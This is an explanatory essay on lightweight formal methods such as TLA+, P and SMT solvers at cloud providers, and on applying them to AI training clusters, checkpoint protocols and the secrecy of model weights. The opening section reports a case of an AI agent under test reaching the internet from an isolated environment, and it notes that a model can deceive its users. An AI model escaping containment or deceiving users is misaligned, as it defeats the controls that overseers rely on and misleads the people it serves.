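# Lightweight formal methods at cloud providers and their use for AI infrastructure

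## Partial verification, and the parts of an AI training cluster

Lightweight formal methods are partial, largely automated checks of a computer system against a precise description of what it may do. Ordinary engineers run them and accept a weaker guarantee than a full mathematical proof. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, have used such checks on production systems since 2011, and engineers at Microsoft and Google have also used them. They have searched the designs of storage and database protocols for errors, tested code against small programs that define the right answers, and proved facts about who can read a file or which machines can reach each other.

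Like cloud providers, companies that train large AI models depend on schedulers, storage, access policies and networks. Which of the providers' methods could give real assurance about these systems?

A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. The research institute RAND and Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Irregular, identified 38 distinct ways of attacking them, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A later RAND report points out that a developer can help protect weights by centralizing them on secured servers, but cannot do the same with the ideas behind the training, which are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. A large training run survives hardware faults only by saving its state and restarting from the saved copy. An error in this process can lose work or, worse,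 let training continue from a damaged copy without anyone noticing. Isolation can also fail. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in September 2026 after an agent under test reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access to it.

Two days after that report, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk. Formal results could supply some of the evidence about infrastructure, but none of these methods shows that the trained model behaves well. A correctly stored, well-guarded model can still deceive its users, and nobody has defined honesty for a language model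 as precisely as an engineer can define who may read a checkpoint file.

### A lock shared by two processes

Jeannette Wing, in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods*, defined formal methods as "mathematically based techniques for describing system properties". Two AWS engineers, Brooker and Desai, use the term more broadly in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, where it covers theorem proving, random testing and the monitoring of running systems. This broader use is reasonable when the methods share a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system may do, against which someone checks a design or a program.

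In a small example, two processes, A and B, share a lock so that only one at a time writes to a file. Each process is idle, waiting for the lock, or writing. A *state* of the system records what A is doing, what B is doing and whether the lock is free. The specification gives the starting state (both processes idle and the lock free) and the permitted steps. An idle process may begin to wait. If the lock is free, a waiting process may take it and begin to write. A writing process may stop, which frees the lock.

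An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. In this example, the invariant is that A and B never write at the same time. The two processes have nine possible combinations of local states, and the permitted steps lead to only eight of them. The invariant holds because the ninth, in which both are writing, can't be reached.

Suppose a programmer splits taking the lock into two steps: a process checks whether the lock is free, then marks it as taken. A checks and finds the lock free. B checks before A has marked it and also finds it free. Both then mark the lock and write, which corrupts the file. Each process followed its instructions, and the fault occurs only when the steps happen in this order, so a conventional test may run for years without triggering it.

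Invariants alone are easy to satisfy, since even a lock that never admits any process satisfies this one. A *liveness property* rules out such a lock by requiring that something wanted eventually happens, such as every waiting process getting to write. Even the correct lock fails this requirement unless the specification also assumes fairness, because A could release the lock and retake it forever while B waits. A finite sequence of steps ending in a bad state is enough to refute an invariant, but refuting a liveness property takes a run that continues forever, or stops for good, without the wanted event. Brooker and Desai warn that some cloud failures fit neither category neatly. For instance, a system whose clients keep retrying after an overload may not recover until someone cuts the load well below its normal level.

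Checking every state is easy for two processes but soon becomes impossible as more are added. With *n* processes of *k* local states each, there are up to *k*ⁿ combinations. This growth is called *state explosion*. With three local states each, two processes have up to 9 combinations, ten have 59,049 and twenty have about 3.5 billion. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster with 504 graphics processors (GPUs). One process for each GPU would give about 10²⁴⁰ combinations, not counting messages in transit or the contents of disks. Engineers therefore check small models, with a handful of workers instead of hundreds, and assume that a mistake in the protocol will show up at that size. This assumption often holds, because many ordering errors need only a few participants.

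### What a pass establishes

Among the main techniques, those that give stronger guarantees generally take more effort to apply. The comparison is loose, because some techniques examine running code, while others examine a design or a set of rules.

Property-based testing takes the least effort of these methods. An engineer states a property, and a tool generates inputs, often long sequences of operations, and checks the property on each. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, report testing one AWS storage program on tens of millions of random sequences before each deployment. A pass establishes that the property held on every generated input, but not that it holds on other inputs, including those the generator could never produce.

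Systematic concurrency testing runs real code under a scheduler that controls the order of events. If the scheduler tries every ordering within the tool's bounds, a pass shows that none of them breaks that test, but if it samples orderings at random, a pass covers only the ones sampled. In either case, a pass doesn't cover tests with other inputs or more threads. Bornholt and colleagues use both kinds of scheduler because exhaustive search does not scale to their whole program. Even a relatively small end-to-end test of it involves tens of thousands of atomic steps, and the largest involve more than a million.

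To model-check a design, engineers describe the system in a language such as TLA+ or P, and a checker explores the states that the description allows. A completed search establishes that no reachable state of the model, at the sizes tried, breaks the invariant. It does not establish that the invariant holds at larger sizes, or that the code matches the model. The split lock is an example of the second problem. If the designer models "take the lock" as one step and the programmer implements it as two, the check will pass but the code will have the bug.

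An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true. An engineer writes the bad case as a formula, such as one describing a request that comes from outside the company and that an access policy allows. If the solver finds such a request, it returns it as an example. If it finds that no such values exist, it has proved that the bad case is impossible for every request, which testing could not do. The proof doesn't show that the formula matches the policy as the live system applies it, or that the engineer asked about the right bad case. The solver may also run out of time and give no answer.

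A full proof of code shows that the program itself meets its specification on every input. It does not show that the specification is right, or that the compiler, processor and disks behave as the proof assumes.

Partial verification has less than a tenth of the overhead of full verification. Bornholt and colleagues report that their models and test harnesses are 20% of the size of the code under test, compared with an overhead of three to ten times for formally verified systems. In one verified key-value store, researchers wrote seven lines of proof for every line of implementation. People wrote those proofs, so the ratios may be a poor guide to the effort needed when an AI system writes them. AWS has used proof where a security boundary justified the effort. Brooker and Desai cite Cedar, a language for access policies, and Firecracker, the program that keeps a customer's virtual machine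 apart from its host.

The word "verified" on its own is therefore hard to interpret. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats a formal check's assumptions and coverage as part of the result researchers should report.

### What "lightweight" gives up

The term "lightweight" dates from the 1990s. In *Lightweight formal methods*, Jackson and Wing argued that industry would not adopt formal methods as long as the benefits came only after a massive investment. They said a proof usually cost ten times as much as the specification, and the specification alone was often more than a project could afford. They proposed using formal methods in a deliberately partial way. Engineers should use a less expressive language so that a tool can analyse it, model only the details that carry a known risk, look for errors instead of proofs, and describe a large system through several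 incomplete specifications. They admitted that nobody understood well how to combine such specifications.

They expected the objection that this is only testing under another name, since a clean result no longer proves that errors are absent. They answered that the main problem with testing is that it misses bugs that are present, not that it can't prove their absence. A checker that checks every state in an enormous state space finds those bugs far more reliably than tests that sample a tiny share of cases. This argument is a strong defence of model checking but a much weaker one of property-based testing, which also samples.

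Bornholt and colleagues, who worked on ShardStore, a storage program inside Amazon's S3 service, used "lightweight" in a more practical sense. Their usage is the easiest way to understand later uses of the word in industry. The checks have to run automatically, engineers without training in formal methods have to be able to extend them, and the results have to stay valid as the code and its specification change. In return, the team accepted weaker guarantees than those of full verification, which they judged impractical at their scale. The third requirement matters most for AI infrastructure, where code also changes fast, because a proof about an old version of a program doesn't show that the current version is correct.

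### The parts of a training cluster

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source language models, describes a working cluster in enough detail to serve as an example. Each machine, or node, has eight GPUs, and a fast network connects the nodes. The largest model in the family has 375 billion parameters.

The *scheduler*, Slurm, assigns nodes to jobs. A *job controller* runs on top of it and has three operations: submit starts a run, terminate stops it cleanly, and recover relaunches it from the most recent valid checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. A separate monitor reads the training loss (the model's prediction error) every 30 minutes and rewinds the run if the loss stays too high. An obvious invariant for a controller is that two launches of the same job never write to the same place at once, which is the same guarantee a lock provides. An obvious liveness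 property is that an interrupted job eventually gets past the point where it was interrupted.

The K2-Horizon run broke that second property. The loss spiked near step 200,520, and the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times. It got past that stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000. A model checker given that property would have reported the loop as an error, but the developers had deliberately chosen not to prevent it. They treat repeated failure at the same place as a sign that the checkpoint is suspect, and leave an engineer to pick an earlier one. A specification that matches their intention would have to say that either the job advances or an engineer steps in. No such specification would cover the spike itself, because the loss can shoot up while the controller and the store both work as designed.

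The *workers* do the training, usually one process per GPU. At each step they combine their results through *collective communication*, operations in which every worker contributes data and waits for the outcome. The usual example is the all-reduce, which adds up the workers' proposed corrections to the weights and gives each worker the total. *From Detection to Recovery* notes that a single slow node stalls the entire job. The job also stalls if a worker never calls the operation, or calls operations in a different order from the others.

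The *checkpoint writer* saves the training state in pieces, called shards, which the workers write in parallel. In the K2-Horizon runs, this happened about every 250 steps. The system deleted older checkpoints to save space, kept a subset for evaluation, and copied completed ones to Amazon S3 on a schedule. No restart or upload should treat a checkpoint as complete while a shard is missing, and the clean-up should never delete the copy that a restart is about to need. Both requirements are invariants over several programs that run at the same time and can crash at any moment.

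*Access control* decides which principals, meaning users, roles or services, may read those files. The K2-Horizon developers publish their models, so they have little reason to worry about theft. A company that keeps its weights secret has to guard the copy in cloud storage as well as the original, and the upload job is one more principal with permission to read everything.

The *network* determines which machines can exchange messages. The cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* physically separates computation, storage and management traffic. Its operators did this to keep the three from slowing each other down, not to keep intruders out. The security property would be that no path leads from a machine running untrusted code to the weights or to the internet.

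Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scored results of its own attempts, puts more of that untrusted code inside the system. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a setup that combines GPU training, separate deployments that run the current model, and a fleet of sandboxes, spread over several clusters, where agents carry out tasks. In *PlexRL* (2026), a controller without any model state issues requests, a scheduler admits them and keeps each job's operations in order, a router passes them on, and long-lived workers hold the model. Because the scheduler makes all decisions about shared resources, a design model of the scheduler alone could cover many of the conflicts between jobs.

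All of this runs on software that the training team mostly did not write. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists the training framework, the communication library, the GPU driver and the container's base image among the dependencies of every checkpoint. A formal check of the controller or the checkpoint writer will normally assume that these dependencies behave correctly.

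## Checking a design before it is built, with TLA+ and P

An engineer can check the design of a job controller or a checkpoint writer before writing any of its code. Engineers at AWS first checked designs with TLA+, Leslie Lamport's mathematical language for describing a system as states and transitions. They ran the checks with TLC, the program usually used for TLA+. Many later began using P, which is closer to ordinary programming.

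### How TLC finds an error

A TLA+ specification begins with its *variables*, which hold everything the model records about the system. An *initial condition* gives their starting values, and a *next-state relation* defines the steps the system may take. In this relation, an unprimed name is a variable's value before the step, and a primed name is its value after. For example, *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) uses min′ = (min + 1) mod 60 for the minutes of a clock. The engineer then adds the properties that TLC should check.

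Hillel Wayne, in *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, uses a small example in which two processes each add one to a shared counter. A process reads the counter into a private copy, then writes back the copy plus one. With slightly different names, and an invariant as the property, the specification looks like this:

```
VARIABLES x, copy, at

Init     ==  x = 0  /\  copy = <<0, 0>>  /\  at = <<"read", "read">>

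Read(p)  ==  at[p] = "read"
             /\ copy' = [copy EXCEPT ![p] = x]
             /\ at'   = [at EXCEPT ![p] = "write"]
             /\ x'    = x

Write(p) ==  at[p] = "write"
             /\ x'    = copy[p] + 1
             /\ at'   = [at EXCEPT ![p] = "done"]
             /\ copy' = copy

Next     ==  \E p \in {1, 2} : Read(p) \/ Write(p)

Correct  ==  (at = <<"done", "done">>)  =>  (x = 2)
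```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `=>` means "implies". The variable `at` records what each process will do next. The expression with `EXCEPT` changes one process's entry in a list and leaves the other unchanged. `Next` allows either process to take either kind of step whenever that step's conditions hold. The invariant, `Correct`, requires the counter to be 2 once both processes have finished.

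TLC searches breadth-first. From the initial state it generates every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on, skipping any state it has already seen. This system has 13 reachable states. One of them breaks the invariant, and TLC prints the path that leads to it:

| State | Step just taken | Copies | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Process 1 reads | 0, 0 | 0 |
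| 3 | Process 2 reads | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Process 1 writes | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Process 2 writes | 0, 0 | 1 |

Both processes read 0, so both write 1, and one addition is lost. Four of the six orderings end this way. TLC examines every state three steps from the start before any state four steps away, so no path to an error is shorter than the one it reports. This matters in a large model because a person has to read the trace and work out what went wrong. A depth-first search, which follows one ordering to its end before trying another, might return a path of hundreds of steps to the same error.

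The same search works on designs that people intend to build. *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023) describes a scheme for choosing which node of a replicated system should save a snapshot of its data. One invariant was that two nodes are never eligible at the same time. The model checker found a sequence of steps that broke this invariant, even though the design looked simple.

### Ten systems at AWS

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reported that AWS engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems and that seven teams were using it. Their 2015 article, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, gives results for six components. Engineers wrote some of the models in PlusCal, a notation that resembles a programming language and compiles to TLA+.

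| Component | Lines in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage): network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
| S3: moving data between machines | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database): replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks): volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager: shared data structure | 223 | No bugs found; missed a liveness bug |
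| Lock manager: replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug; confirmed a risky optimization |

DynamoDB is the most convincing case, because Tim Rath had already tried other methods on the same design. He had tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had stress-tested it on real hardware. He had also written detailed informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and specified the system in a couple of weeks. Running on a cluster of ten machines, TLC found a sequence of failures, recovery steps and normal operations that could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps. Reviews and tests had missed the bug, and Rath was convinced that more of the same work would not have found it.

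Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, modelled an algorithm with a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found it in seconds. His team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but when he added it to the model, TLC found the same failure through a different sequence of events, and only a stronger fix passed. A model seems especially useful for checking a fix, because engineers who understand one bad sequence well are inclined to block only that sequence.

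These reports come from people who were promoting the method inside their company, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. They do include a case where TLC missed a liveness bug because the engineers who modelled the lock manager's data structure had not used it to check liveness.

Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to use TLA+ to predict overloads that clients prolong by retrying requests, because the system breaks no logical rule and still makes progress, though too slowly to be useful. An engineer could specify an upper limit on response time, but real disks, operating systems and networks have no guaranteed limit. AWS now uses simulation for this problem, and Brooker and Desai report that its tools can reuse TLA+ and P models to estimate the distribution of response times.

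### Why AWS turned to P

Newcombe and colleagues wrote that engineers from entry level up got useful results from TLA+ within two to three weeks, some of them studying on evenings and weekends. Brooker and Desai later reported that once TLA+ spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to become productive with it, apparently because it looks more like mathematics than like the programming languages they knew. Both accounts can be true, because the early users were mostly people with a hard problem who chose to learn the language. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), in *TLA+ at AWS*, put "survival bias?" beside the claim that people learned it quickly.

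AWS has developed P since 2019. A P model consists of state machines that send each other messages, which is how Amazon's programmers already think about their services. In P, the example of the counter could have three machines, one for the counter and one for each process. Each process sends a read request, waits for the reply, and then sends a write request. The error appears when both read requests reach the counter before either write request. The mathematics of the search is the same, but the programmer describes what each machine does when it receives a message instead of writing one relation over the whole system.

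The main published use of P is in S3. Until 2020, S3 offered only *eventual consistency*, so a program that saved a new version of a file and read it back could occasionally receive the old one. According to All Things Distributed's *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021), the cause was a cache of information about each stored object. A write could pass through one part of the cache while a later read went to another. Reading from the permanent store every time would have fixed this but made S3 slower.

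The S3 team kept the cache and added a component called a witness, which receives a notice every time an object changes. Before answering a read, the cache checks with the witness whether its copy is out of date. If it is, the cache discards the copy and fetches the current one from the permanent store. The design must provide *strong read-after-write consistency*, meaning that a read that begins after a write has finished returns the data from that write or a later one.

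This has to hold when several clients write to the same object at once and when machines fail. It also has to hold almost without exception, because S3 was serving tens of millions of requests a second. At ten million a second, a one-in-a-billion error would occur about every 100 seconds. Brooker and Desai report that modelling the protocol in P removed several design bugs early and let the team adopt optimizations it would otherwise have considered risky. The team also wrote proofs of the cache algorithm, ran integration tests and extended the model checking to runnable code. All of this took more work than the implementation, so "lightweight" describes the individual methods better than the whole project.

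Checking a model can also help engineers make a system faster. Engineers modelled the commit protocol of Aurora, an AWS database, in P and TLA+ and found a way to cut a distributed commit from two network round trips to 1.5 without weakening its safety properties. A round trip is a message and its reply, so the change removes one of four message delays. Brooker and Desai don't give the protocol or the models, so outsiders can't repeat the check. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that engineers are more willing to try a shortcut when they can test it against every ordering of events in a model.

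By 2023, a search of Amazon's code had found more than 100 TLA+ models, according to a talk by Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche. The models covered S3, DynamoDB, EBS, the computing service Lambda and several internal services, though many may be out of date. The talk describes TLA+ use at AWS as "grassroots and ad hoc": an engineer with a hard problem learns the language, writes a model, repairs the protocol and moves on.

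### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft has published a fuller example for its database Cosmos DB, which keeps copies of data around the world. *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* (Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe, 2022) specifies what a client of the database may observe and leaves out how the servers work. The project took two person-months and produced a 390-line specification.

The model has four variables. A log lists all writes, and a *commit index* marks how much of the log a majority of replicas worldwide hold. A *read index* marks how much every replica holds, and an *epoch* number rises at each failure that may lose data. One action moves the two indexes forward. Another deletes everything in the log beyond some point after the commit index and raises the epoch. This second action represents every way a failure can destroy a recent write, which lets a short model describe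 a large system. TLC checked 14 safety and 10 liveness properties, exhaustively for logs of up to six writes and on random runs of up to 100 steps.

Microsoft's documentation said that a client using a setting called consistent prefix would never see writes out of order, but the model showed that it could. Suppose a client writes A and then B, and each write reaches three of five replicas. The client may read B from one replica and then A from another that has not yet received B. Microsoft rewrote the passage. Hackett and colleagues also argued that most of the documentation's region-by-region guarantees were redundant. The Cosmos DB team agreed for single reads and writes but kept the text because transactions, which the model did not cover, behave differently.

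Hackett and colleagues also explained an outage that had affected thousands of Azure subscriptions over 28 days. A front-end server wrote a task to Cosmos DB and assigned it to a worker, which sometimes could not find it. Microsoft's original review attributed the failures to a routing change that had made the two servers use different regions. The database guaranteed that a client would see its own writes if it presented a token from its earlier operations, but the model showed that the front-end server had never passed its token to the worker. This older fault rarely caused errors while both servers used the same region. When Hackett and colleagues added the token to the model, the error disappeared. A training controller that records a checkpoint in such a database and then has workers load it could have the same fault.

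Cosmos DB already had public TLA+ specifications when this project began. They did not model data loss, so checking them could not show how the database behaves after losing data.

Lamport collects further reports from Microsoft in *Industrial Use of TLA⁺*. The Cosmos DB team found a serious error in its algorithm for multi-location writes while specifying it, before it had any code. Another group modelled a heavily tested data structure just to practise PlusCal, and TLC found a safety violation. A page of this kind naturally attracts testimonials, but these agree with the AWS reports about which errors testing misses.

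Much less is public about Google's use of these methods. Lamport's page lists one Google project, in which engineers used TLA+ and its proof system to verify data structures for grouping tens of billions of data points. That project proved a concurrent algorithm correct, and the page describes no model of a Google storage or scheduling service. *Implement and Verify Google Spanner in TLA+* (2025) describes a model of Google's Spanner database, but it is a personal blog post based on a 2012 paper. Google may use such methods more than it publishes. Lamport notes that companies rarely discuss their engineering process and almost never release their specifications.

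### A correct design and incorrect code

Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the code implements the checked design. Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we don't." They gave three reasons to use it anyway. First, if the design is wrong, the code will almost certainly be wrong too, because a coding mistake is very unlikely to cancel a design mistake. Second, engineers write better code when they understand the design better. Third, a strong invariant from the model can become an assertion, a check in the running program that stops it or raises an alarm when the invariant fails.

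The first reason is sound, and the AWS bugs support it, since tests of the code had failed to reveal errors in the design. But it shows only that a correct design is necessary, not that the finished system works. The reason about assertions does more to support that conclusion, though an assertion can usually check only one machine's part of the state. Brooker (2024) argues that verifying the code should not be the only goal, because TLA+ and P help engineers think through a design faster before they build it. That is a good enough reason to model a new protocol, but it is not enough for an outside reviewer who wants assurance about a running cluster.

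The gap between code and model also grows with time, because nothing forces an engineer who changes the code to change the model. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche list preventing this drift among the things TLA+ does poorly, and Brooker's *Fifteen Years of TLA+* (2024) still listed the gap among the problems for the future. Work on the problem includes AWS's tool PObserve, which compares logs from running systems with their P models. *Notes from the TLA+ Community Event* (2025) also reports work to connect TLA+ to fuzzers, trace validators and compilers.

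*The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) raises a different doubt about model checking, which used to give perhaps 80% of the confidence of a proof for 20% of the effort. That trade-off looks worse if AI systems can write the proof. Checkers that visit states one by one were also technically out of date by the mid-1990s. Symbolic checkers, which handle whole sets of states as logical formulas, can check far larger models. But they are harder to understand, and a small change to a formula can make a check that took under a second time out. The essay concludes that ordinary engineers kept using the older kind because they can see what it does. Being easy to understand will probably remain an advantage, since somebody still has to understand a specification well enough to know whether it describes the right system.

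### Properties that TLA+ cannot express

Even if the code matched the model perfectly, this would help only with properties that an engineer can write down. Interest in TLA+ rose sharply in September 2026, after the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mentioned that the company's Opus model had used TLA+ to find errors in concurrent code. Wayne (2026) responded with *What TLA+ can and can't check*, which lists what the language does not cover.

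TLA+ properties describe single states, single steps or what eventually happens, so an engineer can't directly require that a restart finish within ten steps. A common workaround is to add a variable that records the history and state an invariant about that variable. TLA+ properties also can't cover real time or floating-point arithmetic, so engineers can't use them to check most questions about the numbers in a training run.

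A deeper limit is that a TLA+ property must be true or false of each run taken alone, and a system satisfies it only if every run does. Engineers therefore can't directly state that something is *possible*, for example that from any state an operator could still stop the job. To check whether an event can happen at all, they can assert that it never happens and have TLC look for a run in which it does. But one such run doesn't show that the event is possible from every state. Engineers also can't state requirements on averages or percentiles, because a single slow response doesn't refute a claim about the average.

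Many secrecy requirements are *hyperproperties*, which are requirements on a set of runs taken together. A company that wants to show that its model weights do not leak could require that no program outside an approved list ever reads the weight files. This is an ordinary invariant, and TLC can check it in a model that includes crashes and restarts. But people can learn a secret without reading the file that holds it. In *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, Wayne gives the example of Alice, who hides her friends list on a social network. The page comparing Alice with Eve still shows Bob as a mutual friend, so a visitor can infer that Bob is on the hidden list.

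The stronger requirement, *noninterference*, is that what outsiders observe must not depend on the secret. No single run can show a violation. For example, a server's 41-millisecond response time reveals something about the weights only if the time would have been different with other weights.

Engineers can check this in TLA+ by describing two copies of the system as one larger system, which is called *self-composition*. The copies hold different weights and receive the same requests from outside, and engineers check as an ordinary invariant that outsiders see the same results from both. The drawback is that the combined system can have many more states, up to a trillion for a design with a million. Lamport and Schneider extended the technique to a wider class of secrecy conditions. They also cite a TLA+ proof of a related property for a model of PharOS, a commercial operating system.

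Their analysis also makes the objection about code more serious. If an ordinary property holds for a design, it holds for any program that does only what the design allows, but some secrecy properties don't carry over. Suppose a design lets a server wait any time up to a second before it answers. An observer of the design learns nothing from the delay, since every delay is possible with every secret. But a programmer might write a server that waits longer when a certain bit of the weights is 1. The design permits every run of this server, yet the delays reveal the bit. Checking logs against the model would not expose the leak, because every log would pass.

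Strict noninterference is also the wrong requirement for a company that sells access to its model, because every answer depends on the weights. It needs a limit on how much information about them gets out. *Verifying Differential Privacy in TLA+ via Self-Products* (Yavuz, 2026) checks a limit of this general kind. Differential privacy requires a randomized program M to satisfy Pr[M(d) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ A] for every set of outputs A and any two inputs d and d′ that differ in one record. A small ε means that the output reveals little about that record. Yavuz pairs two runs, replaces their random draws with a free choice of a shared value, and adds up the privacy loss in an extra variable. The requirement then becomes the invariant that both runs end with the same output and the total loss is at most ε. The examples are short sequential programs, and the guarantee protects only one record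 in a data set. Protecting a whole file of weights in a distributed system would require much more.

Wayne suggests the easier approach of finding an ordinary property that implies the hyperproperty. For weights, a company could settle for an invariant that implies a weaker secrecy claim. The invariant might require that all data leaving the machines that hold the weights pass through one gateway, and that the gateway send at most one gigabyte a day. The TLA+ specification would use a variable to count the bytes sent and reset it in a step that represents a new day, and TLC could check the design. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 375 billion parameters takes up 750 gigabytes, so an uncompressed copy would take about two years to leave through the gateway. The invariant would not stop a customer from training an imitation on the model's answers, and it would cover only the routes that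 the engineer had included in the specification.

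## Modelling how a training job saves checkpoints and restarts

AMD's *Fault tolerance and elastic training* describes restarting from a checkpoint as the simplest way to recover a training job. Engineers can model this procedure the way AWS engineers modelled their storage and database protocols, and a small model fits in about twenty lines of TLA+.

Details vary between systems, but in a typical protocol, each worker writes its shard of the training state to shared storage at fixed intervals, say every 50 steps, and reports to a coordinator. Once every worker has reported, the coordinator publishes a manifest that lists the shards and marks the checkpoint complete. If a machine fails, the whole job stops. For example, PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, kills all surviving workers as soon as one fails. A controller then replaces the machine and begins a new attempt, in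 which every worker starts again and loads the shards listed in the latest manifest.

JobSet, a feature of the open-source cluster manager Kubernetes (2025), can act as the controller. If one job in a set fails, JobSet can recreate the entire set, which then resumes from the last checkpoint.

Newer variants lose less time but let events overlap in more ways. *FailBench* (2026) compares several of them. In asynchronous checkpointing, a background thread writes the shard while training continues, so a worker may fail several steps into an unfinished save. In just-in-time checkpointing, workers save only when the cluster warns that it is about to stop them. In Red Hat's example of a 70-billion-parameter model, a save takes five to ten minutes and the cluster kills the job ten minutes after the warning, so one worker could easily finish its shard while another does not.

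### Where the order of events matters

A worker's report can arrive after the worker is gone, and the coordinator then has to determine whether the report is still valid. Faster restarts probably make this more common, because old messages have less time to arrive or expire before the new attempt begins. In a 5,000-node test described in DaoCloud's *Kubernetes x JobSet*, restarting the containers in place took 10 seconds instead of 130.

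Two coordinators may also run at once. A controller that loses contact with a coordinator can't determine whether the coordinator has crashed or the network is slow, so it may start a second one while the first is still collecting reports. Each could then publish a manifest for the same step.

A program can also act on outdated information about the cluster. Kubernetes controllers work from a local copy of the cluster's state. According to Kubernetes (2026), people usually notice a stale copy only after a controller in production has done something wrong. Since version 1.36, four controllers, including the one that runs jobs, compare their copy with their own last write and do nothing if the copy is older. This check doesn't detect later changes by other programs.

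The program that deletes old checkpoints has to identify the ones still needed, which is harder when copies exist in several places. *TierCheck* (2026) describes a system that keeps checkpoints in local memory, other machines' memory and remote storage, and uses a single cluster-wide watermark to determine what to delete from all three.

Finally, the number of workers may change at a restart, for instance when no spare machine is available. If a job shrinks from three workers to two, a coordinator that still expects three reports will wait forever. The third worker's old shard may also remain in storage, and a program that loads every file it finds will load it too. Even a complete checkpoint may not fit the new job. Lian, Kurilenko and colleagues explain in *Universal Checkpointing* that ordinary distributed checkpoints are tied to the arrangement of workers that wrote them. Some newer formats,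 including the one described in NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, allow a job to resume with a different arrangement.

### A checkpoint from two attempts

In a hypothetical example, two workers, A and B, start from the checkpoint at step 50. In attempt 1, A writes its shard for step 100, but the network delays its report to the coordinator, and B crashes before writing its own shard. The controller starts attempt 2, again from step 50. This time B reaches step 100 first, writes its shard and reports. A's report from attempt 1 then arrives. The coordinator now has a report from each worker, so it publishes the manifest. B's shard comes from attempt 2, but A's file still holds what A wrote in attempt 1.

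A model of this protocol needs six variables:

- `attempt` is the number of the current attempt.
- `wrote` is the set of workers that have written their shard in this attempt.
- `shard` records which attempt wrote each worker's file.
- `reports` holds the reports still in the network.
- `counted` is the set of workers whose reports the coordinator has accepted.
- `manifest` is empty until the coordinator publishes, and then records which attempt each shard came from.

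There are four actions and one invariant:

```
Write(w)    ==  w \notin wrote
                /\ wrote'    = wrote \union {w}
                /\ shard'    = [shard EXCEPT ![w] = attempt]
                /\ reports'  = reports \union {w}

Receive(w)  ==  w \in reports
                /\ reports'  = reports \ {w}
                /\ counted'  = counted \union {w}

Publish     ==  manifest = <<>>
                /\ counted   = {"A", "B"}
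                /\ manifest' = <<shard["A"], shard["B"]>>

Restart     ==  manifest = <<>>
                /\ attempt   < 3
                /\ attempt'  = attempt + 1
                /\ wrote'    = {}
                /\ counted'  = {}

OneAttempt  ==  (manifest # <<>>)  =>  (manifest[1] = manifest[2])
```

The symbol `#` means "not equal to", `\union` adds to a set and `\` removes from it. The listing leaves out the starting values and the lines that keep all other variables unchanged. `Restart` covers the crash, the stop and the relaunch in one step. It clears the coordinator's list but not `reports`, because restarting the programs does not empty the network. The limit of three attempts keeps the number of states finite. The variable `shard` lets the engineer state the invariant that all shards in a manifest come from the same attempt, though a real storage system need not record this information.

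TLC, which finds a shortest path to an error, would print a trace like this one:

| State | Step just taken | Attempt that wrote A's and B's files | Reports in the network | Reports counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start of attempt 1) | none, none | none | none |
| 2 | A writes and reports | 1, none | A | none |
| 3 | Restart; attempt 2 begins | 1, none | A | none |
| 4 | B writes and reports | 1, 2 | A, B | none |
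| 5 | Coordinator receives A's report | 1, 2 | B | A |
| 6 | Coordinator receives B's report | 1, 2 | none | A, B |
| 7 | Coordinator publishes the manifest | 1, 2 | none | A, B |

No shorter run breaks the invariant, since a mixed manifest requires two writes with a restart between them, two received reports and a publication.

The model treats writing a shard and reporting it as a single step. This simplification hides no error here, because the coordinator cannot distinguish a worker that crashes between the two from one whose report never arrives, and the model already includes that case. It would hide an error if a worker could report a shard before the data had safely reached the disk.

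### Adding an attempt number

To repair the protocol, an engineer can put the attempt number in each report and have the coordinator ignore reports with an old number. Two lines of the model change:

```
in Write(w):    reports' = reports \union {<<w, attempt>>}

in Receive(r):  counted' = IF r[2] = attempt
                           THEN counted \union {r[1]}
                           ELSE counted
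```

A's late report now has no effect, and the coordinator waits until A has written its shard again. The invariant holds because every worker on the coordinator's list has written its shard in the current attempt.

File names also need the attempt number. Suppose A's machine loses its connection to the controller but not to storage. The controller then can't kill the old process, which could overwrite the newer step-100 shard during attempt 2, even if the coordinator ignores its report. TLC would not find this error in the model above because `Restart` stops every old worker at once, so an engineer would have to add an action for a late write. With names such as `step-100/attempt-2/A`, the late write goes to a different file and doesn't overwrite the newer shard.

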